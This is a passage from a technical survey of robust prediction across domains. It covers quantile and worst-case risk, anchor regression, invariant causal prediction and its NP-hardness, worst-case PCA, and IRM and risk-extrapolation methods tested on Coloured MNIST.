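| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
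| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.29 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, $\alpha = 50\%$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, $\alpha = 75\%$ | 1.05 | 0.68 | 2.35 | 4.88 | 5.45 |
| Quantile, $\alpha = 90\%$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, $\alpha = 99\%$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

Training for the 90% or 99% quantile gave the lowest test risk at that quantile. But with only 48 test cameras, the last two columns depend almost entirely on the one or two worst cameras. The lower mean is surprising, because ERM minimises average risk. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that there may be too few test cameras, or that they may not be random draws from the same meta-distribution.

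The second dataset, OGB-MolPCBA, contains molecules from 44,930 training domains and 43,793 test domains. ERM had a slightly lower mean risk than the quantile method at $\alpha = 99\%$ (0.051 against 0.053), but a much higher worst-case risk (16.04 against 7.16). Domains average only 3.6 examples, so one badly mispredicted molecule can produce such an extreme value. The figures printed for group DRO on this dataset are unusable because the quantiles are identical to those for iWildCam, and a median of 1.65 is incompatible with a mean of 0.21 when risks cannot be negative.

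### Whether the worst case is too conservative

On iWildCam, group DRO's mean risk is 32% higher than ERM's, and its risk on the worst test camera is higher too. This is evidence that the largest training risk was a poor surrogate for the largest test risk. Eastwood and colleagues charge that worst-case training is too conservative, but these results don't show that a lower worst-case risk would have required too large an increase in mean risk. The quantile method at $\alpha = 99\%$ reduced both the mean and the maximum risk.

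The argument for minimising worst-case risk is that rare domains may matter most. A health service with 1,000 hospitals that chooses $\alpha = 95\%$ puts no limit on the risk at 50 of them. If most of these are small rural hospitals, the failures will fall mostly on rural patients. Dwork and colleagues began their work hoping to extend the benefits of research at large medical centres to such remote populations.

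A quantile also ignores how bad the excluded domains are. Suppose two predictors both have 20% error at 95% of hospitals, but at the other 5% one has 25% error and the other has 90%. Both have a 95% quantile of 20%. The average risk over the worst 5% of hospitals, which is the CVaR applied to domains instead of examples, distinguishes them. Estimating it requires data from several of those hospitals, and a random sample of 100 hospitals contains only about five.

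Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization*, also want to limit conservatism, but they exclude unusual distributions instead of high risks. They object that group DRO's family, all mixtures of the training domains, doesn't let the user adjust how cautious the method is. Their method represents each training distribution as a point in a space where similar distributions lie close together, and fits a ball around most of the points. The user can adjust the size of the ball, and the decision minimises the worst-case cost inside it. A new distribution from the same meta-distribution falls inside the ball with high probability, and its cost is then at most the worst-case cost. A rural hospital unlike all the others could still fall outside. The theory assumes that costs are convex in the decision, and the experiments concern stock levels and investment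 portfolios.

When the rare domains are known, a more direct remedy is to sample more of them. The theorem of Dwork and colleagues holds for any meta-distribution, so a ministry can draw half of its sample from rural hospitals even if they make up only 1% of the total. If the predictor's failure share under this sampling distribution is $\gamma$, it fails at no more than a share $2\gamma$ of rural hospitals. With proportional sampling, the limit is $100\gamma$, which guarantees nothing once $\gamma$ reaches 1%.

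## Linear prediction under interventions

The families in the earlier sections describe how far the data may move or how their weights may change, but not why. An analyst who knows something about how the data arise can define the family by what causes the changes. For example, hospitals may calibrate their laboratory machines differently although the disease develops the same way everywhere.

### Structural equations and shifts

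A *structural equation* gives a variable as a function of its direct causes plus its own noise. An *intervention* changes some of these equations and leaves the others as they were. Suppose $Y$ is the severity of a disease, $X_1$ is an exposure that contributes to it, and $X_2$ is a blood reading that rises with severity:

$$X_1 = \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + \varepsilon_0, \qquad X_2 = Y + A + \varepsilon_2.$$

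The noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The variable $A$ is the machine's calibration error. It is $+1$ at one training hospital and $-1$ at the other, and the two hospitals have equal numbers of patients. At a new hospital, $A$ may be any number $v$. The task is to predict $Y$ by $b_1X_1 + b_2X_2$ with a small squared error.

The reading contains information about severity that the exposure does not, but relying on it is risky because a calibration error $v$ changes the prediction by $b_2v$.

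### An exact penalty for bounded shifts

In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) show that the worst-case squared error over all shifts up to a chosen size equals a least-squares objective with one penalty. They call the variable $A$ that differs between domains an *anchor*. It can consist of several numbers, such as an indicator for each hospital, but no other variable in the system may influence it.

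In any linear system of this kind, the prediction error $R = Y - b\cdot X$ is a weighted sum of noise and shifts:

$$R = w\cdot(\varepsilon + v).$$

The vector $v$ lists the shift added to each equation, and the weights $w$ depend on $b$ and the structural coefficients. In the training data, $v = MA$, where $M$ contains the direct effects of the anchor. Since the noise has mean zero and is independent of the shift, the squared error under a fixed shift is

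$$\mathbb{E}_v[R^2] = \mathbb{E}[(w\cdot\varepsilon)^2] + (w\cdot v)^2.$$

Let $C_\gamma$ be the family of all shifts $v$ that satisfy $(u\cdot v)^2 \le \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[(u\cdot MA)^2]$ for every vector $u$. These shifts fill an ellipsoid, and one of them reaches this bound when $u = w$, so the largest value of $(w\cdot v)^2$ over the family is $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[(w\cdot MA)^2]$.

Both terms are observable in the training data. The quantity $w\cdot MA$ is the average prediction error in a domain, $\mathbb{E}[R\mid A]$, and $w\cdot\varepsilon$ is the deviation from that average. Hence

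$$\max_{v\in C_\gamma}\mathbb{E}_v[R^2] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-\mathbb{E}[R\mid A])^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[R\mid A])^2\big].$$

The analyst does not need to know the structural coefficients. To minimise the right-hand side, one multiplies each domain's average inputs and label by $\sqrt\gamma$, leaves the deviations from these averages unchanged, and runs ordinary least squares on the result.

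### How the penalty weight sets the size of the shift

In the hospital example, $C_\gamma$ contains all calibration errors with $v^2 \le \gamma$. The squared error is

$$(1-b_1-b_2)^2 + (1-b_2)^2 + b_2^2 + b_2^2v^2,$$

and its worst case is smallest at $b_2 = 1/(2+\gamma)$ and $b_1 = 1-b_2$. The table gives the squared error of four such predictors at different calibration errors.

| $\gamma$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $v=0$ | $v=1$ | $v=2$ | $v=4$ |
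|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| $\infty$ | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With $\gamma=1$, the objective is the ordinary average squared error. As *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) notes, ordinary least squares therefore has its own robustness guarantee, which here covers shifts as large as those in the training data. Setting $\gamma=4$ covers shifts twice as large. Only the last predictor, which ignores the reading, is robust to every calibration error, but when the machine is accurate, its error is twice the lowest achievable.

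The training data determine the directions of the shifts in the family, and the analyst chooses only their size. A shift in a direction that never varied in training is outside the family for every $\gamma$. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) suggests choosing $\gamma$ by leaving out one domain at a time and picking the value with the best worst-case performance on the omitted domains. This works only if future shifts resemble the differences between the existing domains.

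The identity also holds when some variables are unrecorded. In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, a hidden variable $H$ influences both the input and the label: $X = A + H + \varepsilon_X$ and $Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$. Ordinary least squares gives a coefficient of about 1.67, although the causal effect of $X$ on $Y$ is 1. If $X$ shifts by 1.8, the squared error is 4.66 with the least-squares coefficient and 5.00 with the causal one. Anchor regression with $\gamma = 1.8^2$ gives a coefficient of 1.38, which lowers the error to 4.24.

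The anchor may even act on the label or on the hidden variable $H$. In a second example, where the shift acted on $H$, the causal coefficient had a higher error than both ordinary least squares and anchor regression at every shift size. Knowing the true causal effect therefore does not protect against changes in a hidden cause.

If the inputs, label and anchor are jointly Gaussian, the objective also equals a quantile of the domain risks, which is the quantity that Eastwood and colleagues minimise. The 90% quantile corresponds to $\gamma \approx 2.7$ and the 95% quantile to $\gamma \approx 3.8$.

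Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested the method on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., treating each day as a domain and predicting rentals from the weather. At the best value, $\gamma\approx2$, the 90% quantile of the daily errors was 10% lower than under ordinary least squares. They chose this value by its performance on the held-out days, so the 10% figure probably overstates the gain somewhat. For the 5% quantile, the best value was about 0.35, because less protection works better on the days that are easiest to predict.

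### Predictors that stay the same in every domain

If the calibration error has no limit, any predictor with $b_2\neq0$ has an unlimited worst-case error, so the best predictor uses the exposure alone. More generally, in a linear causal model, the coefficients of the label's direct causes minimise the worst-case squared error over all interventions on variables other than the label.

The analyst may not know which inputs cause $Y$. In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed *invariant causal prediction*, a way to find them. If interventions never change the equation for $Y$, regressing $Y$ on all its direct causes gives the same coefficients in every domain. The method therefore tests sets of inputs for this property and keeps only the inputs that belong to every set that passes.

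To see how the test works, suppose that the hospitals' machines differ in sensitivity instead of calibration. The reading is $Y+\varepsilon_2$ at one hospital and $2Y+\varepsilon_2$ at the other. Separate regressions at the two hospitals give these coefficients:

| Inputs used | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1 | 1 |
| Reading | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Exposure, reading | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.4 |

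Only the exposure passes, but a set can also pass by coincidence. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the label has variance 1 and its effect is $Y/2$ plus noise in one domain and $2Y$ plus noise in the other. Regressing the label on this effect gives a coefficient of 0.4 in both domains.

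With $d$ inputs, there are $2^d-1$ non-empty sets to test, which is more than a billion for 30 inputs. Existing methods for the general case search all of them, explicitly or implicitly. Gu and colleagues asked whether a faster method is possible.

### Why finding an invariant predictor is NP-hard

Gu and colleagues consider just two domains, in which all variables have mean zero and the covariances among the inputs and between each input and the label are known exactly. They prove, by a reduction from 3-SAT, that it is NP-hard to decide whether some non-empty set of inputs has the same non-zero least-squares coefficients in both domains.

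The reduction starts from a list of $k$ clauses, each containing three different true-or-false variables. Seven of the eight ways to set a clause's variables make the clause true. The reduction creates one input for each of these seven settings in each clause, plus one extra input overall, so $d = 7k+1$.

In the first domain, the inputs are uncorrelated, and each has variance 1 and covariance 1 with the label. Least squares on any subset of the inputs therefore gives each input in it a coefficient of 1. The subset is invariant only if its coefficients are all 1 in the second domain too. This requires the variance of each input in the subset, plus its covariances with the others in the subset, to equal its covariance with the label in that domain.

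The second domain turns this requirement into the 3-SAT problem:

- Each setting has variance $5d$. Its covariance with another setting is 1 if the two belong to the same clause or give some variable opposite values, and 0 otherwise.
- Each setting has covariance $1/2$ with the extra input and $5d+1/2$ with the label.
- The extra input has variance $5d$ and covariance $5d + k/2$ with the label.

The sum for a chosen setting can reach $5d+1/2$ only if the extra input contributes the $1/2$ and the setting conflicts with no other chosen setting. The sum for the extra input has the required value only if the set contains exactly $k$ settings. An invariant set must therefore contain one setting from each clause, with no contradictions between them, so its settings form an assignment that satisfies all the clauses. Conversely, every satisfying assignment gives an invariant set.

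With two clauses, $d=15$ and $5d=75$. If the two chosen settings agree, each has a sum of $75+0.5=75.5$ and the extra input has a sum of $75+0.5+0.5=76$, both as required. If one setting makes a variable true and the other makes it false, their sums are 76.5 and the test fails.

The invariance problem remains hard, under randomised reductions, even when the data identify the solution. This is because 3-SAT remains hard in the same sense when there is at most one satisfying assignment, and each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one invariant set. More data cannot help, because the covariances are already exact.

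Approximating an invariant predictor is also hard. In this construction, finding a predictor whose mean squared difference from an invariant one, summed over the two domains, is below $1/(20d)$ of the label's variance would solve 3-SAT. A refined construction gives the same result for a tolerance of order $d^{-\epsilon}$, for any fixed $\epsilon>0$. It remains open whether approximation within a constant tolerance is also hard.

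The theorem is about finding an invariant predictor, not calculating a worst-case risk. Small problems remain easy because a computer can check every set of inputs, and ten inputs give only 1,023 non-empty sets. Anchor regression avoids the search by assuming that domains differ only by added shifts and that the shifts to be covered are bounded. Its objective is then convex in the coefficients, and it can be minimised without choosing a set of inputs.

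### A penalty on unstable inputs

Gu and colleagues propose a surrogate that replaces the search with a penalty on each input. For input $j$, let $\beta_j^{(e)}$ be the coefficient from regressing the label on that input alone in domain $e$, and let $\bar\beta_j$ be the coefficient from the pooled data. The inputs have variance 1 in the pooled data, and $s_{e,j}$ is the variance of input $j$ in domain $e$. The weight

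$$w_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m} s_{e,j}\big(\beta_j^{(e)} - \bar\beta_j\big)^2}$$

measures how much the prediction from this input varies across the $m$ domains. The surrogate then minimises

$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pooled}}\big[(Y-\beta\cdot X)^2\big] + \lambda\sum_{j} w_j|\beta_j|.$$

Inputs with stable coefficients incur no penalty, whereas the norm penalties that arise from Wasserstein balls ignore differences between domains.

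This surrogate is the exact solution of a worst-case problem. Let $\Sigma$ be the pooled covariance matrix of the inputs and $u_j$ the pooled covariance of input $j$ with the label. The family contains every distribution whose inputs have covariance $\Sigma$ and whose covariance between input $j$ and the label lies within $\lambda w_j$ of $u_j$. For such a distribution,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\beta\cdot X)^2 - Y^2\big] = \beta^\top\Sigma\beta - 2\sum_j\beta_j\,\mathbb{E}[X_jY].$$

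In the worst case, each covariance shifts by $\lambda w_j$ in whichever direction increases the risk, which adds $2\lambda\sum_jw_j|\beta_j|$ in total. The result is twice the surrogate, up to an additive constant. Subtracting $Y^2$ from the squared error compares the predictor with one that always predicts zero. Without this subtraction, the maximum would be infinite because the family does not limit the variance of the label.

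In an example from the paper, $X_1$ causes the label $Y = X_1+\varepsilon_0$, and $Y$ causes two other inputs, $X_2$ and $X_3$. In the first domain, $X_2$ and $X_3$ each equal $\frac23Y$ plus noise. In the second, $X_2$ is $\frac12Y$ plus noise and $X_3$ is $\frac14Y$ plus noise. The weights for $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are 0, 1/6 and 5/12 (the paper prints 1/4 for the last, but its equations give 5/12). The table shows the resulting coefficients and the squared error on the pooled data and in a new domain where $X_2$ and $X_3$ are pure noise with variance 1.

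| $\lambda$ | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ | $\beta_3$ | Error, pooled data | Error, effects are noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 1.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.65 | 1.19 |
| 3.5 or more | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As $\lambda$ grows, the predictor moves continuously from pooled least squares to the causal solution and gives up the less stable effect first.

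This path reaches the causal solution only if every cause has penalty weight zero, which may not hold when causes are correlated. Suppose $Y = X_1+X_2+\varepsilon_0$, where both causes have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.2 in one domain and 0.6 in another. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ alone then gives coefficients of 1.2 and 1.6, so the surrogate would penalise $X_1$ although it is a cause.

Gu and colleagues therefore extend the weights to sets of inputs. The weight of input $j$ becomes the smallest variation in prediction among all sets of at most $k$ inputs that contain $j$. For large enough $\lambda$, the method then recovers the causes if each cause belongs to an invariant set of at most $k$ inputs and the data identify the solution. This holds, for example, if the causes form uncorrelated groups of at most $k$. With 100 inputs, there are 4,950 pairs to check but about 75 million sets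 of five, so the method is efficient only when $k$ is small. If the causes have no such structure, the search is again exponential.

The experiments used $k = 2$. One task was to predict the daily returns of two property companies, American Tower and Simon Property Group, from the previous day's returns of 100 large US companies and the same day's returns of the other 99. The researchers trained on two periods of 100 days, tuned on the next 200 days and tested on four later periods. They measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in returns that the predictions explain, which is negative if predicting zero would be better. In the worst test period, the surrogate averaged an $R^2$ of 0.13 for American Tower and 0.05 for Simon Property Group. Anchor regression averaged $-0.20$ and $-0.02$. The only positive average among the other three methods was 0.05, for American Tower.

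The other task was to predict four climate variables from the previous seven days, with 1950 and 2000 as training domains and 2020 as the test domain. The surrogate had the lowest error on all four variables, but its errors were only 2–4% lower than those of anchor regression, the next best method. These differences are smaller than the standard deviation across repeated runs. The experiment also had only one test year, so it measured performance under one change and did not test the worst case over several.

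### Compressing data from several domains

The family in the last surrogate restricts only covariances, and this restriction also makes a different worst-case problem exact. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) compresses data with many variables to a few directions that retain as much variance as possible. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* studies how to choose these directions when each domain has its own covariance matrix $\Sigma_e$.

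PCA on pooled data can miss all of the variance in one domain. In one example, three uncorrelated variables have variances 0.9, 0.1 and 0 in one domain and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 in the other. Pooled PCA keeps only the first variable, which explains 90% of the variance in the first domain and none in the second. The best worst-case direction combines the first and third variables and explains 36% in both.

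If the columns of $V$ are orthonormal directions, the reconstruction error is

$$\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) - \mathrm{tr}(V^\top\Sigma V),$$

where the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. This expression is linear in $\Sigma$, so its maximum over all weighted averages of the $\Sigma_e$ occurs at one of the source domains, by the same argument as for mixtures in group DRO. But the family is larger than the set of mixtures, because it contains every mean-zero distribution with such a covariance, whatever its shape. The result also holds for regret, which is a maximum of linear functions of $\Sigma$ and so is largest at a source domain too.

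The outer minimisation is still non-convex because the directions must be orthonormal. The researchers used gradient descent from five random starting points. In their comparisons, it usually did about as well as specialised methods, but it is not guaranteed to find the best directions.

They tested the approach on ecological measurements from 13 world regions, randomly splitting them 20 times into five training and eight test regions. In 16 of the splits, minimising the worst-case regret, with each region's variance rescaled to the same total, explained more variance in the worst test region than pooled PCA did. The median gain was seven percentage points. The theorem may not apply to the test regions, since their covariances may not be averages of the training ones. Ordinary PCA with equal weight for each region also improved the worst case, though usually by less, so part of the gain comes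 from balancing the regions.

Low worst-case reconstruction error does not imply invariance. A direction shared by all the domains may be left out if it explains little of the variance in each.

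## Penalties that stand in for unseen domains on Coloured MNIST

Invariant causal prediction selects among separate input variables, but the inputs to an image classifier are pixels, and a stable property such as an animal's shape is a complicated function of many of them. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed learning such properties with a neural network. Their test case, Coloured MNIST, uses handwritten digits to recreate the problem of the cow on the beach. Krueger and colleagues later used the same task to test a different method, which penalises differences between the training risks.

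### Digits with an unreliable colour

The task is to decide whether a digit is low (0–4) or high (5–9). Arjovsky and colleagues flip 25% of the labels at random, so even a classifier that recognises every digit is wrong a quarter of the time. They colour each digit red or green, and the probability that the colour matches the label depends on the domain. In the version that Krueger and colleagues describe, a green digit has the label "high" with probability 80% in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

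The table gives the error rates of two simple rules, one that looks only at colour and one that looks only at shape.

| Rule | First training domain | Second training domain | Average | Maximum | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 20% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 90% |
| Shape | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Colour has a lower error than shape in both training domains, so relying on it gives a lower average error and a lower maximum error. Using shape as well does not help a yes-or-no classifier, because colour is right more often than shape when the two disagree, even in the first domain. Group DRO covers only mixtures of the training domains, so it does not discourage the use of colour either.

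### Negative weights on the training risks

The difference between the training domains is a hint that the reliability of colour could change further. Krueger and colleagues use this hint by letting the weights in the group DRO maximum fall below zero. Their method, minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx), minimises

$$\max_{\lambda}\ \sum_{e=1}^{m}\lambda_e R_e(f), \qquad \sum_e\lambda_e = 1,\quad \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{\min},$$

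where $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero or negative. To find the maximum, give every domain the minimum weight $\lambda_{\min}$ first. This leaves a total weight of $1 - m\lambda_{\min}$ to distribute, and the best use of it is to put it all on the domain with the highest risk. Hence the maximum is

$$(1 - m\lambda_{\min})\,\max_e R_e(f) + \lambda_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(f).$$

For the colour rule, with risks of 0.2 and 0.1 and $\lambda_{\min} = -1$, this gives $3 \times 0.2 - 0.3 = 0.3$. The shape rule's value is still 0.25, so MM-REx selects the shape rule.

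The value 0.3 is the colour rule's risk in a real domain. The domains differ only in how often colour matches the label, so giving the first domain a weight of 2 and the second a weight of $-1$ produces a domain with a match rate of $2 \times 80\% - 90\% = 70\%$. The test domain corresponds to weights of 8 and $-7$, since $8 \times 80\% - 7 \times 90\% = 10\%$. Swapping these two weights would give an impossible rate of 160%, so the family can contain "distributions" with negative probabilities. The maximum is still an upper bound on the risk in every real domain that the weights can produce, but impossible domains may make it unnecessarily high.

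On this task, a minimum weight of $-3$ is already enough in theory, whatever the loss function. The family then includes a domain where colour matches the label half the time and so carries no information, which means no predictor can beat the best shape-based one there. That shape-based predictor has the same risk at every colour rate, so its worst-case risk is the smallest possible.

### From equal risks to a variance penalty

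With two training domains, the MM-REx objective equals the average risk plus $(\tfrac12 - \lambda_{\min})$ times the absolute difference between the risks, so lowering $\lambda_{\min}$ gives this difference more weight. For any number of domains, Krueger and colleagues show that the objective is at least $\max_e R_e - \lambda_{\min}\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest gap between two risks. The objective therefore grows without limit as $\lambda_{\min} \to -\infty$ unless all the risks are equal.

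This motivates the variance penalty from the two-predictor example, which Krueger and colleagues call variance risk extrapolation (V-REx). It minimises

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(f) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1(f), \dots, R_m(f)),$$

and it also forces the risks to be equal as $\beta$ grows. The colour rule scores $0.30 + 0.0025\beta$ and the shape rule 0.50, so V-REx prefers shape once $\beta$ exceeds 80. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx more stable to train. In MM-REx, the domain with the highest risk changes rapidly from step to step once the risks are close, and the direction of the updates changes with it. The variance has no such abrupt change.

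*Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) replaces the variance penalty with a penalty on the standard deviation of the domain risks. Unlike the variance penalty, this one comes from a worst-case problem. It uses the formula that a $\chi^2$ ball gives for the losses on examples, with domain risks in place of those losses. The formula is always exact if the domain weights may be negative. Xie and colleagues call the penalty equivalent to MM-REx, which is true for two domains. With three or more, the constant that makes the objectives match depends on the predictor's pattern of risks, so the two methods can select different predictors.

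Equal risks can also identify causes. Krueger and colleagues prove this for a linear causal model in which the analyst observes all the causes of the label, no intervention changes the label's equation, and the noise is the same everywhere. Suppose the predictor has a wrong coefficient for some input, and take the last such input in the causal order. If an intervention fixes this input at a value $x$, the squared error is a quadratic function of $x$, which takes any value at most twice. Three interventions at different values therefore cannot all produce the same risk, so a predictor with equal risks across three such interventions on every input must have the causal coefficients.

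### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues aim for a different kind of equality. Their method, *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. The same $w$ must be the best possible classifier for those features in every training domain:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

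For squared error and cross-entropy, this means the average label given the features is the same in every domain where those features occur. Shape satisfies the condition on Coloured MNIST because a high digit has the label "high" 75% of the time in both domains. Colour does not, because a green digit has that label 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other.

The problem has two levels, because checking a representation requires solving a separate minimisation in each domain. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes the problem as generally infeasible. Gu and colleagues proved that a related problem, finding a set of inputs with invariant coefficients, is NP-hard even in linear models.

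The practical version, IRMv1, avoids the inner problem. It treats the network's whole output as $\Phi$ and fixes the classifier at $w = 1$. If multiplying the output by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the risk in some domain, then $w = 1$ is not optimal there. IRMv1 penalises the slope of the risk at that point:

$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\sum_e\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w} R_e(w\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2.$$

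With labels and features coded as $+1$ and $-1$ and half the squared error as the loss, the slope for a network that outputs $a$ times the colour is $a(a - 0.6)$ in the first training domain and $a(a - 0.8)$ in the second. Both slopes are zero only when $a = 0$. For a network that outputs $a$ times the shape, the slope is $a(a - 0.5)$ in both domains, so the penalty is zero at $a = 0.5$.

Arjovsky and colleagues rejected a more obvious penalty, the distance between $w$ and the best classifier in each domain, because it behaves badly near the solution. When the representation shrinks a spurious feature almost to nothing, the best classifier can undo this with a huge coefficient, so the distance grows as the feature fades and drops suddenly when it is gone. The slope penalty is smooth, although the whole problem remains non-convex.

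### When an invariant predictor solves the worst-case problem

An invariant predictor leads to low worst-case risk only under assumptions about the family of domains. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that all domains come from one causal model through interventions. The interventions may change anything except the average label given its direct causes, as long as the causal graph has no cycles and the variance of the label given those causes stays within a finite range.

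Suppose also that the inputs include all the direct causes of the label, and consider squared error. The predictor that outputs the average label given these causes has a risk equal to the noise variance in each domain, so its worst-case risk is the largest noise variance allowed. No predictor can do better, because the family includes a domain where the noise variance is largest and an intervention has fixed every input that is not a direct cause at a constant. Only the causes carry information about the label in that domain, so every predictor's risk there is at least the largest noise variance. On Coloured MNIST, the domain where colour is uninformative plays the same role.

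IRM minimises the training risk among the invariant predictors, because invariance alone does not rule out a predictor that ignores every input.

The learner must also be able to recognise invariance from the training domains. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training domains extends to the whole family if the training domains are diverse enough and there are at least $d - r + d/r$ of them, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the number of independent features in the representation. With 100 inputs and 50 features, the learner would need 52 domains to meet this condition. They could not prove a similar result for non-linear models, although two domains seemed to be enough in their experiments.

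### Test accuracies and how the penalties were tuned

Krueger and colleagues compared the methods on Coloured MNIST. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with the variation between runs after the ± sign.

| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 ± 0.9 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 ± 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 ± 4.6 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
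| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |

All three penalties nearly match the accuracy of the greyscale model, which receives no colour information, while ERM and group DRO do far worse than guessing. V-REx beats MM-REx by 2.6 points, more than either method varies between runs. IRM falls between them, and its differences from both are within its own variation between runs. ERM and group DRO also exceed the 85% training accuracy that colour alone can give, so they have memorised some of the randomly reversed labels.

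However, the researchers tuned the penalties on the test domain. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy over the training and test domains, but chose the settings for ERM arbitrarily. Krueger and colleagues reused the IRM settings and warn that this tuning makes the task unsuitable as a benchmark. The results show that a penalty can make a network ignore colour when the researchers already know what the test domain looks like. Kamath and colleagues also trained networks with squared error and selected the IRMv1 model by its training objective instead. Its test loss was notably higher than that of always predicting zero.

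The timing of the penalty also matters. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, a strong penalty from the start pushed the network towards a constant prediction before it had learned anything useful. A late penalty failed because ERM alone drives both penalties to nearly zero once the network has memorised the training set. As with unregularised group DRO, there is then almost no loss left to compare. The best time to increase the penalty was when the gap between training and validation accuracy began to grow. This gap can be measured on images that resemble the training data, so it might allow tuning without the test domain.

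Krueger and colleagues also altered the task so that the frequencies of classes, digits or shades of colour differed between the training domains. V-REx was more accurate than IRM in all three versions. At strong imbalances, they tried 340 random settings for each method. IRM never exceeded 50% test accuracy, and V-REx did so in only 2% to 24% of the trials, depending on the version.

### A spurious feature that satisfies the linear condition

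IRMv1 tests only whether rescaling the output would help, which is weaker than the full IRM condition. Kamath and colleagues show that the difference can matter even with unlimited data. In their example, shape matches the label 90% of the time in every domain, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other. Unlike in Coloured MNIST, the stable feature is also the more reliable one, so the task should be easier.

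A predictor that treats the two classes symmetrically has two free values: its output $a$ when shape and colour both indicate $+1$, and its output $b$ when shape indicates $+1$ and colour $-1$. Requiring zero slope gives one quadratic equation per domain, each describing an ellipse, and the two ellipses cross at four points. One is the zero predictor and another is the shape predictor, $a = b = 0.8$. The other two use colour, and one of them has the lowest training loss of the four. The table compares this lowest-loss predictor with ERM and the full IRM solution, using half the squared error as the loss.

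| Method | $a$ | $b$ | Loss, colour matches 80% | Loss, colour matches 75% | Loss, colour matches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with zero slope only | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The third predictor depends on colour even more than ERM does. The full condition rules it out because the average label when both features indicate $+1$ is about 0.95 in the first domain and 0.93 in the second. The slope condition does not rule it out because the errors in $a$ and $b$ cancel. Adding domains does not help, since the same four points satisfy the equation at every colour rate. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a matching version of Coloured MNIST, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM. The two had about the same test loss, although the theory predicts that exact IRMv1 solutions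 do worse than ERM.

Even the full condition can select the wrong predictor. In another example, two inputs both have an invariant relation to the label. The loss from using the first is 0.47 in every domain, while the loss from using the second varies from about 0.455 to 0.50. If the second input's loss is near the low end of this range in every training domain, IRM selects that input, although the first has the lower worst-case risk.

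Exact invariance is also fragile. With three training domains and the original task's 25% label noise, both forms of IRM find the shape predictor. When Kamath and colleagues changed the noise to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and changed the colour rates by similarly small amounts, only the zero predictor satisfied the slope condition exactly. Random sampling produces such differences in any finite dataset. A moderate penalty tolerates them better than an exact constraint does, but the theory doesn't determine how strong the penalty should be.

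### Too few domains, or domains too far apart

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies how many training domains IRM needs. In its model, some features relate to the label in the same way in every domain, while $d_e$ "environmental" features relate to it differently across domains. If the data are a linear function of the features, then under mild conditions IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more than $d_e$ training domains. With $d_e$ or fewer, its solution generally uses environmental features.

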